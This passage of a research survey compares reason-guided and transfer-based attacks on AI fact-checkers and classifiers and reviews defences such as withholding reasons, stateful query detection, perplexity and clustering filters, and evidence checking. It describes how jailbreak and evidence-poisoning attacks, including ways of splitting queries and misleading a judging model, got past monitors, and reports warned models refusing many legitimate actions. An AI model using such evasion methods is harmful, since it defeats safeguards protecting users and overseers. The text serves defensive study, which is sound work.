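An attacker can combine sources of feedback. *SEP-Attack* does this in a limited way by preparing candidates on surrogates and then using the target to find one that works. BBA, a competing query-based attack, uses the target's scores to train a surrogate during the attack. In one Deceptor test, GPT-4o guessed the reasons while Llama-3-70B supplied the verdicts.

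A fuller hybrid would use a surrogate's reasons to write a text, submit it to the target, and read the target's reasons only if the text failed. DEJA's results give a rough idea of the possible savings. On financial questions, its tuning needed about three rounds of five to ten versions each, or roughly 15 to 31 queries per document. For 100 questions, that comes to between 1,500 and 3,100 queries to the target.

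If 73 of 100 documents tuned on a surrogate also worked on the target, the attacker would need 100 queries to test them all and would then tune only the remaining 27 on the target. The total would be about 500 to 940 queries, around a third as many as tuning all 100 on the target. The real saving might be smaller, because the remaining questions are probably harder. None of the studies described here tests this hybrid with a target that states its reasons.

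Reusing one document across several models takes fewer tokens per success than tuning a separate document for each. DEJA processed about 29,000 tokens to tune a document for a financial question. Tuning separately for all six models would take about 174,000 tokens and produce 5.2 successes on average, or 33,000 tokens per success. A document tuned on one model and reused on the other five would produce about 4.5 successes for 29,000 tokens, or 6,400 per success. These estimates assume that tuning takes the same number of tokens on every model. An attacker who cares about only one target gains nothing from successes on the other five.

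### Has anyone compared them at equal cost?

None of these studies compares an attack guided by the target's stated reasons with a purpose-built transfer-based attack on the same task using the same resources. SEP-Attack's comparison uses scores and labels, and it allows the competing attacks ten times as many queries as SEP-Attack. Huang and colleagues compared their debate method with ADMIT, but neither attack uses the target's reasons.

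Song and colleagues come closest to comparing the two. Their cross-model test kept the attack and the number of rounds the same and changed only which model's reasoning traces guided the revision. Success usually fell when the traces came from a surrogate model instead of the target, which suggests that the target's own traces contain useful information that a surrogate's don't. But the attacker also copied each model's style of reasoning, so the advantage may come from imitation as well as from answering objections. The test also used only one surrogate at a time, while an attack designed for transfer could use several and keep only the texts that worked on all of them.

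The better choice may depend on the attacker's limits. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts on surrogates but has only two or three chances on the target might do better with transfer. Refining inputs with the target's stated reasons could work better for an attacker with one target, a small budget and freely available reasons.

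## What can defenders do, and what does withholding reasons cost?

A defender can interrupt a reason-guided attack when the target outputs its reason, when the attacker sends the next query, or when the target processes the revised text or planted evidence. Most tests of such defences use attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, which can make the defence look stronger than it is.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work on twelve popular defences. Attackers who adapted to those defences raised their success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

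### Saying less

The simplest defence is to return only a verdict. No one has measured exactly how much protection this would give, and even He and colleagues never ran Fact2Fiction entirely without the justification. An attacker can also use another model to guess the reason for the verdict.

Some attacks can succeed without the model's reasons if the attacker can make enough queries. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) searches for text that gets a harmful request past a safety classifier, and learns only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), BPJ succeeded on 77% of the 35 harmful requests tested, with up to 250,000 queries allowed for each.

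A defender could instead give shorter reasons. For the false claim about the Port Ellery lighthouse, the target's reason might be "a published source contradicts this", without naming the harbour guide. *When AI Persuades* (2026) also suggests limiting free-form explanations, but to stop persuasive wording from making people trust wrong answers. It leaves comparing them with fixed templates to future work.

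Delaying the model's reasons would slow an attack that needs a new one for each revision. If each reason arrived a day late, ten rounds of revision would take ten days. Fact2Fiction would be delayed by only one day, because it uses a single justification. None of the studies described here tests delays.

Some developers already withhold part of their models' reasoning traces. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed users a summary written by a model. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, also returned summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 returned the full trace. Hiding the trace in one product does little to protect an open-weight model such as R1, because an attacker can run a copy and read the full trace. The three main targets of AdversarialCoT were all open-weight models, so its results don't show how much an attacker could learn from a summary.

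### Watching the queries

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, say that rate limits can counter most query-based attacks, though they don't test this. A limit would certainly hamper BPJ. It would do much less against DEJA, which needed about three rounds of tuning, or against Bethany and colleagues' attack on fact-checkers, where most successes came within four attempts. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

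Defenders can also look for a series of similar queries. A stateful defence records earlier queries and uses them to judge new ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea for adversarial examples, after observing that attacks often send many slightly different versions of one input. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that adaptive attackers could beat four such defences.

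Making the detector more sensitive also makes it flag more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch for a given rate of false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, 1,000 of them from attacks. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

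Similarity is harder to judge in text than in images, because an attacker can reword a query freely and honest users often ask similar questions. Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that deals with this in stages:

1. A classifier judges each query on its own.
2. Software turns the query into an embedding and adds it to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
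3. When a group reaches five queries, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether the group looks like an attack.
4. If it does, the system blocks the group and any later query that falls into it.

This reduced BPJ's success rate from 77% to 0%. For PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each failure, the rate fell from 80% to 9%.

The researchers then adapted both attacks. One adaptation kept the queries from being grouped together, and the other misled the model that judges the groups. With either change, the attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. In the first adaptation, the attacker had the unusual advantage of practicing with the same grouping settings as the defender.

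In a third adaptation, an attacker tries to get ordinary users blocked. The attacker mixes harmful requests with harmless questions on one topic, which could make the system block that topic for everyone. A fact-checker might block ordinary users even without an attacker, because thousands of people may submit the same rumour on the same day. It would have to distinguish them from one person testing different wordings.

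### Filtering the text

Perplexity filters look for unnatural text. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each word (strictly, each token) from the ones before it:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random characters and awkward substitutions have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

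Perplexity filters miss most texts written by a language model because those texts usually read naturally. In *From Insight to Exploit*, a filter set to flag 1% of benign texts missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts. A version that measured perplexity in short stretches missed 98% to 100% of them, but only 7% of the cruder prompt injections in one of the spam sets. For Fact2Fiction, He and colleagues report that the perplexities of planted and genuine evidence overlapped substantially.

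Asking a language model to spot the altered texts worked even worse. The detector missed 95% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts while flagging 6% to 31% of benign ones. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, it flagged benign texts more often than adversarial ones. The same detector caught every prompt injection without a false alarm.

Defenders can also paraphrase the input before judging it, which may remove the wording that fooled the target. This corrected the verdict on 16% to 25% of Dynamic Deceptor's spam messages, but on at most 10% of its hateful, toxic or false political texts. Language models tend to soften offensive language when they paraphrase it, which can hide what the target should detect.

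He and colleagues tested paraphrasing differently, by planting documents for one wording of a claim and having the fact-checker judge another. They also tested a clustering filter, which divides the retrieved documents into two groups and treats tightly packed ones as suspicious, since planted documents often resemble one another. The table shows the share of verdicts each attack reversed at the 1% budget.

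| Target and attack | No defence | Reworded claim | Clustering filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

Rewording did little, probably because both fact-checkers already generate their own search queries. Clustering helped much more, especially against PoisonedRAG, whose documents vary less than Fact2Fiction's.

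Even with the clustering filter, each system attacked with Fact2Fiction gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of the claims it had originally judged correctly. Some of these errors may have come from the filter itself, because genuine reports of the same event can also resemble one another. The published results don't include the filter's effect on accuracy without an attack.

Neither Fact2Fiction nor Dynamic Deceptor adapted its attack to these defences, so the defences' failures are stronger evidence than their successes. A filter that misses an attack not designed to evade it will probably also miss one that is. But an attacker who knew about the clustering filter could try to evade it by making the planted documents less alike.

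Some defences withstand persistent attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked the model's responses for secrets before users saw them, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This approach doesn't transfer easily to fact-checking, because software can search a response for a known password but can't recognise a wrong verdict without knowing the right one.

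### Checking the evidence

True and false statements can look alike, so a filter that examines only the wording has limited ability to tell them apart. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an AI agent should instead fact-check what it retrieves. The agent would choose which claims to check, search for other evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain its decision to the user. For Port Ellery, it might compare the newsletter item about green paint with the harbour guide and find out who publishes the newsletter.

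To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, such as an appeal from a fake charity. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

| Information given with the document | Average share of misleading documents passed on |
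|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| A fact-check | 39% |
| A warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

These results show what agents could do with good checks, because the checks were written for the experiment and always supported the right conclusion. Schlichtkrull notes that leading automated fact-checkers judge only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. If fact-checks were right 62% of the time and had no effect when wrong, the agents would pass on about 58% of the misleading documents instead of 39%. Wrong checks could also do harm by endorsing a false document, and an attacker could poison the evidence used for the checks.

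Wan and colleagues propose Deceptive Intent Shielding for evidence that is hard to disprove. An analyst model reads each piece of evidence, infers what its writer was trying to achieve, and writes a warning that might point out selective quotation or misleading framing. The target receives the evidence with this warning in front of it.

The researchers tried this on MisBelief's false evidence, which had raised GPT-5's average belief in the hardest claims from 1.94 to 3.91 out of 5.

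| Analyst model | GPT-5's belief with the warning | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 3.37 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 20% |

GPT-4.1 was the most effective analyst, but it had also written the false evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be good at recognising its own kind of deception. Defenders seldom know which model an attacker used, so the results for the other two analysts are probably more realistic.

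It is also unclear whether the analyst detects deception or only support for a claim. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 classified about 99% of the false evidence as directly or indirectly supporting the claim it accompanied. Honest evidence also supports claims, so this doesn't show that a model can identify deceptive intent. All the claims in the main test were false, so a warning that made the target doubt everything would also have scored well. Schlichtkrull's test has the same gap because it included no documents that should have been passed on.

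### When caution blocks legitimate requests

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this problem. They gave five models 196 false notices, such as a fraudulent request for payment, each matched with a legitimate notice. The models first rated each notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for payments, messages and calendar changes. In some runs, the researchers warned the models about misinformation in advance.

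| Model | Harmful actions: no warning | Harmful actions: warning | Legitimate actions: no warning | Legitimate actions: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

For Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices, but it also prevented 41 correct actions per 100 legitimate notices. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. If half of all notices were false, it would be worthwhile as long as a harmful action was at least 1.9 times as bad as a blocked correct action. If only 1% were false, a harmful action would have to be about 185 times as bad.

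Lowering a model's trust in a text also may not change how the model acts. When given no warning, the models still acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. A defence such as Deceptive Intent Shielding could therefore lower a belief score without preventing the harmful action.

Training worked better than warnings in some cases. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real attacks. Llama's rate of harmful actions was 27%, compared with 97% for a version trained only on genuine notices. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 16% and 99%. Llama lost about three percentage points on legitimate requests, but Gemma fell from 99% to 84%. When they removed the initial credibility question, Llama's rate of harmful actions rose to 71%. They didn't test attackers who adapted to the warnings or the training.

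### What people lose without reasons

Withholding reasons also harms people who aren't attacking anything. If a platform rejects a true post about the lighthouse because its harbour guide is out of date, the author can correct the mistake only after learning that the guide was the problem. According to Zhong and colleagues, people can use an accurate explanation to check the data, appeal, improve their situation or consider legal action. Auditors can also use reasons to find repeated errors, such as a filter treating one dialect as abuse.

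Reasons matter even more in fact-checking, because the public needs to see the evidence behind a verdict. But Liu and colleagues note that justifications also make fact-checking systems more persuasive. That can be harmful when the verdict is wrong. *When AI Persuades* found that the style of an explanation could make incorrect answers seem well supported.

Visible reasons may sometimes improve security. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied groups of AI agents in which adversarial members tried to influence the honest ones. In all eight pairs of runs, the adversaries had less effect when agents could read the honest members' reasons. In a smaller test of another scenario, visible reasons again reduced the effect of the attack, but the adversaries took control earlier on average than when the reasons were hidden.

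Sometimes the law doesn't let defenders withhold reasons. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, requires online platforms and other hosting services to give reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. The reasons must cover the relevant facts, the rule the content broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal, and must be as specific as reasonably possible. The duty doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform can reject bulk spam without helping the spammer improve it.

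Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them, such as those about credit or employment. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Zhong and colleagues point out that US credit law already entitles rejected applicants to a specific explanation, however complex the lender's algorithm is.

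Neither EU article generally requires a bot that answers questions about public claims to justify a "refuted" verdict, so its operator has more freedom to withhold details than a platform that removes someone's post.

### How much does secrecy protect?

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much a defender loses by disclosing whether its model was trained to resist adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer-based attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. Attacks generally worked better when the attacker's surrogate model and the target were both defended or both undefended. An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can therefore choose a better surrogate.

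The table shows how often target models misclassified images under one of the attacks.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will choose a defended surrogate and cause errors 36.41% of the time. The defender can do slightly better by secretly using an undefended model with probability q. The best value of q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

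58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives a q of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Announcing a fixed choice therefore leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off. Across all nine attacks and two image collections, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

These costs are small, and they arise only if an open defender has to announce one fixed choice, which makes it predictable. A defender could instead publish the odds and choose at random for each image. The attacker would know that the target was undefended 21.5% of the time but not when, so the error rate would stay at 36.07%.

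A stated reason can reveal much more than whether a model has special training, so disclosing it could do more harm. But the study doesn't include stated reasons or attackers who query the target, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much more.

### Middle courses

Zhong and colleagues tested a way to give reasons that are true but reveal little. Their method, Faithful Defense, works with models made of explicit rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It might tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. The statement is true, but it doesn't reveal that the rule also applies to older people.

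The method looks for the explanation e that describes the fewest people in the lender's data, without using more than l conditions:

minimise supp(e), subject to |e| ≤ l

Here supp(e) is the number of people who fit the explanation e, and |e| is the number of conditions in it. The explanation must include every condition of the rule that produced the decision. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the system repeats it and reveals nothing new.

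The researchers let attackers send up to 2,000 queries to models trained on three credit datasets. The attackers used the answers to train copies of the models, and some also used earlier explanations to choose each query. Faithful Defense generally slowed the copying on two of the datasets, sometimes to about the rate attackers achieved without explanations. Its advantage was less clear on the third.

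The extra conditions can mislead honest applicants too. The 19-year-old might conclude that waiting until 21 would help, when only a higher income would. The method also needs a model with explicit rules, so defenders can't apply it directly to a language model that writes its reasons in prose. The experiment measured how well attackers copied the whole model, not how quickly they could change one decision.

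Defenders can also give anonymous users a short, standard reason and save the full one for people who verify their identity and appeal. An anonymous user who submitted the lighthouse claim would learn only that a published source contradicted it, while a verified user who appealed would also learn that the source was the harbour guide. Each extra round of a reason-guided attack would then need another appeal. None of the studies described here tests this arrangement.

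This defense would probably work better against repeated revision than against Fact2Fiction, whose attacker needs only one full justification and could get it through a single appeal. It also wouldn't suit a fact-checker that publishes its justifications, because an attacker could read them without submitting anything.
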